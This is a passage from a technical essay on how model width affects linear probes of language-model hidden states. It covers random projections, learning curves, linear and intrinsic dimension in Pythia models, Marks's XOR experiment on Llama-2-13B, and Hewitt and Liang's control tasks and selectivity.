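| Whether one sentence entails another | 78.7 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Sentiment (SST2) | 80.0 | 81.8 | 83.5 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 77.3 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Which of 1,000 words a sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 93.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 49.8 | 57.3 |

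The random projection gained most at identifying words, where it even beat the trained encoder. It gained nothing at detecting swapped words, because pooling discards word order and adding random coordinates can't recover it. Across the ten main tasks, which don't include the last two rows, InferSent led the 300-coordinate vectors by an average of 4.7 points but the random projection by only 2.7. Comparing InferSent only with the smaller vectors would therefore have attributed to training about 2 points that a random projection can supply.

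A random projection alone gives a linear probe no extra expressive power, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The gain comes from a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum over the words in a sentence, which Wieting and Kiela included among their options. They quote Rahimi and Recht for the pessimistic reading of such a success, which is that the "problem was trivial" if even random features could solve it.

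Wieting and Kiela also varied the size of their random encoders from 512 to 24,576 coordinates. Scores rose on most tasks, but the random projections seemed to start overfitting on entailment and sentence similarity. Projecting the vectors of trained encoders up to 24,576 coordinates appeared to make them perform worse.

Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found a similar curve without random projections. They trained ordinary word vectors at several sizes, averaged them over each sentence and tested the results on six classification tasks. The average score rose with size, but each added coordinate helped less than the one before. The published encoders they compared had between 300 and 4,096 coordinates. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) had 512, Sent2Vec had 700 and InferSent had 4,096. At equal size, USE and Sent2Vec had little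 or no advantage over averaged word vectors.

This is weaker evidence about width alone, because word vectors trained at a larger size may also store more information. But another of their results suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the classifier more coordinates to use. When they compared the similarity between sentence vectors with human ratings, without training a classifier, the correlation was 0.56 with both 300 and 800 coordinates. After they normalised the vectors, it was 0.65 with 300 and 0.67 with 800.

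The results of these two studies don't transfer directly to current language models, whose hidden states depend on word order and have gone through many trained layers. A random projection of word vectors is a much poorer representation than even a small transformer's. But the studies still show that a logistic regression can gain accuracy on new examples from extra width, and that this happened on standard benchmarks.

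### Learning curves

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training labels. It can reverse a conclusion based on one accuracy figure. Suppose a narrow model has 20 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and class centres 3 units apart. A wide model has 500 such coordinates and centres 4 units apart. The few-shot formula, with the noise-noise term, gives these accuracies:

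| Labels per class | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 91% | 84% |
| 100 | 93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 97% |

The wide model separates the classes better, but a probe needs many labels to find the right direction among 500 coordinates. With 1,000 labels per class, the probe is 4 points more accurate on the wide model. With only 20, it is 7 points more accurate on the narrow model, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the narrow model represents the concept better.

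Such reversals happen with real encoders. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) scored seven encoders on nine English probing tasks, using between 2,000 and 100,000 training examples. For logistic regression, the correlation between the encoders' scores at two training sizes averaged about 0.8, but it was only about 0.5 for the pair of sizes that agreed least. Results at 2,000 and 100,000 examples agreed least with the rest, although 100,000 was the default in the most popular test suite. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples gave the ranking that agreed best with other settings, which makes it a sensible default but doesn't show that its ranking is correct.

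The size of the test set also matters. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well probes could tell whether a sentence was in the past or present tense, using either BERT, an early transformer with 768 coordinates, or averaged 300-coordinate word vectors. BERT did better by an average of 0.9 to 4.9 points across samples of different sizes. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference reliably, but 4,096 was enough. Detecting differences of a few points between neighbouring model sizes requires test sets on that scale.

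The description length that Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed for probes in 2020 reduces a learning curve to a single number. As Zhu and colleagues explain it, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits a small first batch without compression, which takes one bit per label if there are two classes. Both sides train a probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain and continue. If two models reach the same final accuracy, the one whose probe learned faster has the shorter code. Noise coordinates that slow the probe's learning therefore lengthen a model's code, even if enough labels eventually offset their effect on accuracy.

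A probe also learns less from some labels than from others. Hai and Li probed six open-weight models for demographic information such as gender. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, like "he" or "she", the AUROC was close to 1. In more realistic samples, where many sentences had no marker, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. The smallest share of marked sentences that a test can detect is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so halving that share takes four times as many examples. A low score on a small sample may mean only that the sample was too small. Their experiments concern the sample and not the model's width, but small samples cause the same problem in comparisons across widths.

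Suppose a probe on a larger model is 4 percentage points more accurate than a probe on a smaller one when each is trained on 10,000 labels. If the gap already exists at 20 labels, the larger model's classes are probably further apart relative to their spread, or vary along more dimensions. If the gap appears only after thousands of labels, the larger model's probe is more likely to be combining many weak cues or isolating a signal in a low-variance direction. A learning curve can distinguish these cases, but its test examples usually come from the same contexts as its training examples, so word cues that hold only in those contexts would raise the whole curve just as a general concept would.

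## How many dimensions larger models use, and what becomes decodable

Extra width helps a linear probe only if the hidden states spread into the extra dimensions. In larger models, they fill much of the added space by the measure of dimension that matters for a linear probe, but another common measure barely changes.

### Width, linear dimension and intrinsic dimension

The developer sets a model's width before training. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to hold most of the variance in a set of hidden states, so it depends on the text as well as the model. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on the surface where the states lie, which may be curved. It can't exceed the number of dimensions the states span, which can't exceed the width.

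Suppose a hidden state depends only on the time of year, written as an angle *t* that starts at midwinter. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number locates every state. If the coordinates are cos *t* and sin *t*, the states form a circle, and a linear probe can only split it into two arcs, such as the warm and cold halves of the year. If the model adds cos 2*t* and sin 2*t*, the states form a loop in four dimensions. A linear probe can then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn by checking whether cos 2*t* is positive. With *k* such pairs of coordinates, it can split the year into as many as 2*k* alternating arcs.

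The intrinsic dimension is 1 throughout, so it can't explain why the probe can do more. As with the helix, the probe's ability depends on how many directions the surface bends into, so linear dimension is the relevant quantity for the dimension account.

Researchers usually estimate linear dimension with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) count how many of these directions are needed to account for 99 per cent of the total variance.

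For intrinsic dimension they use a method called TwoNN, which needs only each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In a plane the typical ratio is 1.41, and in ten dimensions it is 1.07, because points in many dimensions have many neighbours at nearly the same distance. If the points are spread evenly in each small neighbourhood, the share of points whose ratio is at most μ is

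*F*(μ) = 1 − μ^(−*I*)

where *I* is the intrinsic dimension. Setting *F* to one half gives *I* = ln 2 / ln(median ratio), though Lee and colleagues fit the whole distribution of ratios. The method looks only at close neighbours, so it hardly registers how the surface bends on a larger scale.

### What grows with width

Lee and colleagues applied both measures to seven Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They took the last token's hidden state at every layer and averaged the results over layers. Some of their text came from the Pile, Pythia's training data. The rest came from a 17-word template with 12 slots (a job, an animal, a colour and so on), each with 50 possible words. In one version, all 12 words varied independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three independent choices per sentence.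 They also shuffled the words of each sentence to destroy its meaning. Each estimate used 10,000 sequences.

The table shows the slopes of the straight lines they fitted to dimension against width.

| Text | Linear dimensions gained per 1,000 coordinates | Intrinsic dimensions gained per 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Template, 12 free choices | 460 | 2.3 |
| Template, 6 free choices | 427 | 1.1 |
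| Template, 4 free choices | 401 | 0.9 |
| Template, 3 free choices | 357 | −0.3 |
| Shuffled templates | 611 to 624 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| The Pile | 812 | 1.7 |

Linear dimension rises with width in an almost perfectly straight line, with correlations above 0.99 on every kind of text. Lee and colleagues describe intrinsic dimension as stable, on the order of ten at any width. That is fair in comparison with linear dimension, but intrinsic dimension also rises with width on the Pile, and the slope is statistically significant. Between Pythia 70M and Pythia 12B, the width grows by 4,608 coordinates. The fitted lines for the Pile imply about 3,700 more linear dimensions and about 8 more intrinsic ones, a large increase for a quantity around ten.

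These results support the dimension account's premise that larger models use more dimensions. They also suggest that the account's strength depends on the probing dataset. Going from Pythia 2.8B to 12B adds about 2,100 linear dimensions on natural text but only about 900 on the most repetitive template. A larger model therefore gives a probe fewer extra dimensions when the probe is trained on sentences from a few templates than when it is trained on varied text.

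However, the 99 per cent cutoff can miss coordinates that contain information. In the middle layers of Pythia 160M, fewer than 50 directions held 99 per cent of the variance of the shuffled sentences. Lee and colleagues traced this to "rogue dimensions", a handful of coordinates with such large values that they account for nearly all the variance. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe, which is common practice, makes the information in the remaining coordinates easy to use.

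A cutoff can also overstate the change that matters for learning from a few labels. The *D* in the few-shot formula is the participation ratio, another measure of linear dimension, which gives more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose the hidden states have ten directions of variance 9 and 1,000 directions of variance 0.01. It takes 910 directions to reach 99 per cent of the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 12. If a wider model splits the same weak variance among 2,000 directions, the number needed to reach 99 per cent rises to 1,810, while the participation ratio stays at about 12. Lee and colleagues computed the participation ratio too, but chose not to interpret it, because it was below the intrinsic dimension and corresponded to only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. That is a good reason to reject it as a count of all the dimensions in use, but a weaker reason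 to ignore it when predicting few-shot accuracy.

Width alone does not determine a model's linear dimension. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) examines networks whose inner layers keep their random starting weights. It reports that, on language modelling, ten directions explained more than 30 per cent of the variance in these networks' hidden states, and that the states were much more concentrated in a small subspace than those of fully trained networks. Some of the spread in a trained model therefore comes from what it learned, which makes abstraction and added dimensions harder to separate as explanations.

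### The high-dimensional phase

Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer within a model, even though the width is constant. Cheng and colleagues measured it at every layer of five 32-layer models (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B), using 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile. Their estimator works like TwoNN but compares more distant neighbours, typically the 32nd and the 64th, because noise distorts the shortest distances.

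In every model, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. It was much weaker on shuffled text and absent from untrained models, and it grew during training. The peak seems to require meaningful processing of language, unlike the extra directions in a wider model.

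Cheng and colleagues then trained probes at each layer. Accuracy for surface properties, such as sentence length and which words a sentence contains, fell before and during the rise. Accuracy for grammar and meaning reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak, on tasks such as detecting swapped neighbouring words and spotting a word that makes a sentence incoherent. These probes were small neural networks, so their accuracy doesn't directly show what a linear probe could decode. But Cheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews, and the classifiers' accuracy levelled off within the peak as well.

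These gains can't come from extra width, since every layer of a given model has the same number of coordinates. But they do coincide with the use of more independent directions and with more sophisticated content. A model may need more of these directions to represent grammar and meaning than to represent a list of words. So abstraction and higher dimensionality don't seem to be mutually exclusive explanations, at least for changes between layers.

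Cheng and colleagues use "abstract" more loosely, to mean concerned with syntax and semantics rather than surface form. They did not test whether their probes transferred between contexts, so sentiment could be easy to decode from a layer that still encodes it differently in film reviews and product reviews.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* gives a reason not to read too much into a high intrinsic dimension. At the layer where probes separated the three types of reasoning perfectly, the hidden states had intrinsic dimensions of 20.6 for deductive tasks, 28.5 for inductive and 33.6 for abductive. The three clusters barely overlapped, but only because the tasks had different formats.

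Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak across three Pythia sizes, using Wikipedia text. The peak was higher in larger models, but not in proportion to their width. It rose much more from 2.8B to 6.9B, where width grows by 60 per cent, than from 6.9B to 12B, where width grows by 25 per cent. In all three models, probe accuracy on grammar and meaning levelled off within the peak. Across the five models of similar size, a higher peak was weakly correlated with better next-word prediction (−0.46 with average surprisal, *p* = 0.09), based on 15 combinations of model and text that are far from independent.

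### Shattering dimensionality

Unlike these measures, one from neuroscience directly shows which labels a probe can read. It grew out of a puzzle about the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons often respond to confusing combinations of things. For example, a neuron might respond to a particular picture only when a monkey is doing a particular task. Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for this in 2013, according to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*.

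Such mixing adds a dimension only if it is nonlinear, as it is with random features. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that nonlinear mixing raised the dimension of the neural population's activity in monkeys performing a memory task. The number of groupings that a linear decoder can read grows exponentially with that dimension.

Shattering dimensionality is a score based on this idea. To compute it, researchers list every way of dividing a set of conditions into two equal groups, train a linear probe on each division and average the held-out accuracies. Four conditions have three such balanced dichotomies, which for the red and blue circles and triangles are shape, colour and XOR. Eight conditions have 35, and sixteen have 6,435. In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues used this measure alongside cross-condition generalisation, which let them find both high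 dimensionality and an abstract format in the same recordings.

On the toy pictures, the colour-dependent code scores 100 per cent, because a linear probe can read all three dichotomies. The consistent code scores at most 92 per cent, because the best linear probe for XOR gets one of the four pictures wrong. A higher score therefore means that linear probes can read a wider range of dichotomies from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses them. The dimension account would predict higher scores in larger models, but so might an account on which larger models track more combinations of concepts.

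### The XOR experiment

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks ran what was in effect a partial test of this kind on a large language model. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that if a model linearly represents two features, it will often linearly represent their XOR too, even when it has no obvious use for it. Marks found this so implausible that he set out to disprove it.

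He started with 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the negation of each one. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Every sentence then had three features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. He ran the sentences through Llama-2-13B and saved the layer 14 hidden state at the final full stop. He trained logistic regressions on 80 per cent of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

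The important label was the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when a sentence begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. Marks chose it because he couldn't think of a reason for a model to compute it. By contrast, the XOR of "not" and truth has a natural meaning, since it shows whether the city is in the country named.

A probe can get 75 per cent on XOR, even if the model doesn't represent XOR, by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present. This rule is wrong only for sentences with both Alice and "not". If the two features add up, so that "not" shifts every hidden state by the same amount with or without Alice, the four groups of sentences sit at the corners of a parallelogram and no linear probe can do better than 75 per cent. Logistic regression may do worse, because on perfectly balanced XOR data its best fit gives both features zero weight.

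Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every XOR he tried. He got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the sentence, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He also subtracted the average hidden state of the negated sentences from the hidden state of each negated sentence, and did the same for the non-negated sentences using their own average. A linear probe then can't detect "not", so the 75 per cent shortcut no longer works and the expected score drops to 50 per cent. The probes still did well on XOR.

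With 2,400 training sentences and 5,120 coordinates, the probe could probably have fitted any labels, so its training accuracy would mean little. Its accuracy on the other 600 sentences is better evidence. A statement and its negation begin with the same name, so they have opposite XOR labels, and a probe that memorised each city's label would tend to get the held-out partner wrong.

### A shuffled network and three follow-ups

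A wide network's random features might have made the XORs decodable by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of Llama's weight matrices along one dimension, which erases what the model has learned but preserves its architecture, width and many of the statistics of its weights. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still produced its own consistent pattern, but the probes were at most 75 per cent accurate on the XOR of the two.

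This is the experiment's most direct evidence against the view that extra dimensions alone explain the result. Both networks had 5,120 coordinates, but only the trained one made the XOR decodable. The control has weaknesses, however. Some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50 per cent, which should not happen with independent training and test sets. Marks identified a likely cause after questions from a commenter. If ten statements mention India and five are true, a random split that puts more of the true ones in the training set must put more of the false ones in the test set. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance.

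If the split separated a statement from its negation, their opposite labels would also lower accuracy. This problem can't have produced the near-perfect scores on the trained network, but it could have hidden a weak XOR signal in the shuffled one. Marks ran a further test with 10,000 examples of random text, partly to check that the below-chance scores would go away. The probes did surprisingly badly on one of the basic features in that test, so the test provides little evidence about XOR.

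Others got weaker results with other models and texts. One researcher put the names in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and tried to decode the XOR of name and sentiment from a different model. Probes for the separate features were more than 90 per cent accurate, but XOR accuracy was at most 75 per cent, which a probe can reach without any XOR representation in the model. The researcher stressed that the result was preliminary. Reviews are longer and more varied than sentences about cities, so the signal may be harder to isolate. Another commenter tested Pythia 70M and found XOR accuracy above 75 per cent only in the last layer at one training checkpoint.

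Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, tried much simpler random networks. He passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random layers and probed for the XOR of two entries. The XOR was decodable when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list, but not when every entry was independent. Transformers store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

The number of competing pairs probably explains the difference. In a network 100 coordinates wide, 100 independent features form 4,950 pairs, and traces of all their combinations are mixed together in those coordinates. Ten features, each copied ten times, form only 45 distinct pairs. If so, random width makes XORs decodable when the input has few independent features compared with the width, which is rarely true of natural text.

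A later simulation with only two underlying variables is consistent with this. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt scrambled two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and fed the result into small neural networks. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as accurately as a probe on a trained one.

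The trained and untrained networks differed in how much of the variance in their activations the two numbers linearly accounted for. At 1,024 units, the share was about 20 per cent in the untrained network and 78 per cent in trained networks, or 99 per cent with a strong penalty on large weights during training. Two directions held almost all the variance in the heavily penalised network, compared with about a quarter in the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the activations from the concept as well as the concept from the activations. A language model represents thousands of concepts, so no single one could account for most of its variance, but the share a concept accounts for could still be compared across model sizes.

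### Where the XORs might come from

If random mixing doesn't explain the result in Llama, training must contribute something. Marks favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of the two he chose, though he didn't find it satisfying. For example, a model might have a feature for Michael Jordan that is active when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. A probe could combine it with the features for the two names to compute their XOR. There is no similarly natural feature for the combination of "Alice" and "not", but many weak correlations could add up to a strong signal.

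Another proposal is that the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads have a limited amount of attention to divide among earlier tokens. If some heads carry information about both "Alice" and "not", they will carry each a little more weakly when the other is present. The four groups of sentences then no longer form an exact parallelogram, and a probe can use even a small deviation if it is consistent.

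Shah thought that models might also compute these combinations partly because they are useful. A model has to combine things with "not" to understand negation, and it may do so indiscriminately. A related suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations before the model can tell which ones later layers will need. These ideas explain combinations with "not" better than they explain the combination of "true" and "banana".

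Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a mechanism that produces XORs as a by-product. He trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. Each of the network's 1,000 neurons gave each input either a small positive weight or a stronger negative one, apparently at random. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table uses Newgas's illustrative weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and ignores the other inputs.

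| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any function of the two inputs. AND is 4 times the first column, minus 4 times each of the middle two, plus 4 times the last. XOR is 6.7 times each of the middle two minus 13.3 times the last. A network trained only for AND therefore also makes XOR linearly decodable. But XOR needs larger weights, and with these numbers its weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads off the first input alone. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore favour the basic feature over XOR when both fit the training data. This was a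 toy network with one nonlinear layer, and we don't yet know whether Llama does anything similar.

Whatever mechanism makes XORs decodable, it can't work for every combination when there are many features. *N* features have 2^*N* − 1 XORs if we count those of three or more features, and Marks worried that a model might represent exponentially more than anyone had supposed. But a theorem by the mathematician Jürgen Forster implies that making every XOR perfectly decodable takes at least 2^(*N*/2) dimensions if all combinations of the features can occur. Llama-2-13B could therefore do this for at most 24 features, and Pythia 70M for at most 18. This limit fits Shah's expectation that XORs become rarer as they involve more features.

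### Decodable XORs and working probes

Marks also pointed out that probes should almost never work in new contexts if XORs are as common as he found, since he detected them in every case he checked, yet probes often do work. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect "Alice" using only sentences without "not". In those sentences, "Alice" and "Alice XOR not" have identical labels, so the probe will rely on both. In sentences with "not", the labels are opposite, so if both directions are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Marks's own truth probe transferred well from Alice sentences to Bob sentences, though less well from plain sentences to negated ones.

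The likely answer is that the XOR directions are much weaker. Negation and name lay along the first and third principal components of Marks's data, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let the Alice and Bob sentences be 1 unit apart along one direction, and let the two XOR groups be *r* units apart along a perpendicular one. The parallelism score for Alice, measured with and without "not", is then

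α = (1 − *r*²) / (1 + *r*²)

The table assumes that sentences within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction, and that "not" itself has a separate direction.

| XOR gap, *r* | Parallelism score, α | Best accuracy on XOR | Accuracy on Alice in sentences with "not", after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
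| 1 | 0.00 | 100% | 50% |

With a gap of 0.1, the code for Alice is almost perfectly abstract, but a probe can still decode an arbitrary XOR with 99 per cent accuracy. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a probe that used only the XOR direction would be right 69 per cent of the time with the same gap. Accuracy on XOR depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise, while the parallelism score depends on its size relative to the main feature. A larger model could therefore make many more arbitrary groupings decodable just by representing sentences with less noise, without becoming any less abstract.

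The results for Llama-2-13B and Pythia 70M would fit such a trend, but the models differ in training data and depth as well as width. Measuring XOR accuracy and the parallelism score on Marks's sentences at every model size in the Pythia family would show whether the two measures rise together.

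## Control tasks and selectivity

The XORs in Marks's experiment were arbitrary combinations of meaningful features, but researchers can also test a probe on labels that mean nothing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made this a standard check. A control task uses random labels assigned by a fixed rule, such as one random label per word. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If probes do better on larger models because of the extra dimensions, accuracy on a suitable control task should rise with model size too.

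### Hewitt and Liang's experiment

Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The hidden states came from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, with 1,024 coordinates. The text was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations, of which about 40,000 served for training. The control had four steps:

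1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word, with common tags more likely, so that the overall mix of labels stays realistic.
2. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a word that word's random tag. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same hidden states.
4. Test it on held-out sentences and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

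The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its hidden state and memorising that word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

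| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

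On tagging, replacing the linear probe with a neural network added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Nearly all the extra capacity helped only with memorising. Cutting the network to ten hidden units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, mostly failed to make the neural networks more selective.

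Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the meaningless tags right. Limiting its rank, which forces the 45 tags to share ten directions, brought that down to 64 per cent. The two-class probes common in work on large models can't be restricted this way, because their weights already form a single direction. A penalty on large weights or a smaller training set can still limit memorisation, though the smaller training set also lowered accuracy on the real dependency task.

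The linear probe tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower at the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it there. Control accuracy differed by 6 points between the two layers even though they have the same number of coordinates, so width is not the only thing that affects it.

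### One label per word or one per example

A control probe can succeed on new sentences because they contain words from the training set. If the control task labels "dog" a preposition in training, it does the same in the test set, so a memorised tag gives the right answer, as in the earlier example with 600 words and one coin toss for each. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

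Many later studies instead shuffle the labels across examples. The word "dog" then gets a new random label each time it occurs, so held-out accuracy stays at chance for any probe on any model. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows this across 13 models, using three possible labels for the state of the evidence given to the model. Accuracy on the real labels rose from 0.69 in a model with 90 million parameters to 0.90 in one with 32 billion, while accuracy on shuffled labels was 0.328 in both.

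Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so if control accuracy is constant across models, selectivity follows the same trend as raw accuracy. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports this pattern, with accuracy on the random-label control staying near chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each test question its own random answer letter and treats above-chance accuracy on those letters as a sign of probe capacity. But because each letter is random, a probe of any size would score at chance on held-out questions, so a large gap between real and control accuracy can't rule out a capacity effect.

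A probe's accuracy on shuffled labels does rise with width if researchers score it on its training examples, as Cover's count implies, but training accuracy doesn't show whether separability helps on new examples. If each word instead gets one random label that it keeps in every sentence, accuracy on new sentences can also reveal an effect of width, because the probe can apply the labels it learned to the same words there.

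A small change in the rule can remove that property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probes on Pythia 410M and 1B that predict, among other things, how probable a two- or three-word sequence is. The control gives each sequence a random value but draws the values for the training and test sets separately, so memorised values are useless at test time. Selectivity on this task shows that the real statistic generalises to new sequences, but it is a poor measure of how much the probe can memorise.

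Shuffled labels still help catch mistakes in the set-up. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural-network probes seemed to recover an object's colour from six language models, with the right answer among the top ten guesses at least 82 per cent of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and a control probe did as well or better in every model, so the result was no evidence that the hidden states identified the object's colour.

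### Two models of different widths

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to tell nouns from other words. The training set has 8,000 distinct, equally frequent words, each with the same vector wherever it occurs, and the test sentences reuse those words. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin once for each word to decide its label. The least-squares formula for random labels gives a control accuracy of 65 per cent for vectors of width 1,024 and 85 per cent for width 4,096. The accuracies below for the noun task are invented.

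| Model | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Error reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (1,024) | 92 | 65 | 27 | 77 |
| Wide (4,096) | 95 | 85 | 10 | 67 |
| Wide, with a better code for nouns | 98 | 85 | 13 | 87 |

The wide model's probe is 3 points more accurate on the real task and 20 points more accurate on meaningless labels. Its extra capacity to memorise words could easily account for the 3-point gain, but this comparison doesn't prove that it does. A probe trained on real labels may use a general direction for nouns instead of memorising words.

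Selectivity is also misleading when accuracy is close to its maximum. In the wide model it can't exceed 15 points, because a perfect probe would score 100 and the control scores 85. Even if the wide model encoded nouns perfectly, its selectivity would be lower than the narrow model's, only because the narrow model's control score is lower.

An alternative score is the share of the control task's error that the real probe avoids:

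error reduction = 1 − (real error / control error)

For the narrow model this is 1 − 8/35, or 77 per cent. It is 67 per cent in the first wide model and 87 per cent in the wide model with the better code, although both wide models have lower selectivity than the narrow one.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe is 5.4 points more selective on ELMo's second recurrent layer than on its first. This advantage disappears when the score is error reduction, which is 90 per cent on both layers. Error reduction is 85 per cent on an untrained version of the network, so the trained layers still score higher.

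Error reduction can exaggerate small differences when both errors are small. If control accuracy is 98 per cent, a rise in real accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent lifts the score from 0 to 50 per cent. Reporting both real and control accuracy at every model size is safer than reporting either summary alone.

Error reduction also depends on the kind of control. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used it to score probes that predict a city's coordinates from its name. With a small neural-network probe, the score rose from 0.48 for BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, to 0.59 for BERT-large, which has 1,024. But they made the control by shuffling the coordinates among cities, so it could not measure an advantage from width. Their Word2Vec result is better evidence against a simple width effect, because those vectors, from the oldest method they tested,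 scored 0.67 with only 300 dimensions.

### Word identity and the prompting experiment

A probe must identify the word before it can recall its random label, so control accuracy depends on how clearly the model encodes word identity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered this dependence when they replaced the usual classifier with a prompt. They trained a sequence of vectors to place in front of the text, and the frozen GPT-2 model produced the tag.

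| Method | Model weights | Real tags (%) | Random tag per word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 |
| Logistic regression | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting seems to learn less of the task by itself than logistic regression does, although its much lower selectivity (19.8 against 40.8) would suggest the opposite. On a GPT-2 with random weights, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which would be right 12.58 per cent of the time, while logistic regression did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, so high control accuracy doesn't show that the probe learned the task by itself.

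The objection is sound, because high control accuracy doesn't show that a probe is too powerful. But the control is still useful. Hewitt and Liang had themselves used differences in control accuracy to compare ELMo's layers, and they described accuracy as the joint result of the probe and the representation.

Control accuracy could rise with model size because the larger model gives the probe more dimensions or because it keeps words more distinct. Comparing Pythia 1.0B and 1.4B, which are equally wide, would show whether control accuracy can rise without extra width.

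### The information-theoretic dispute

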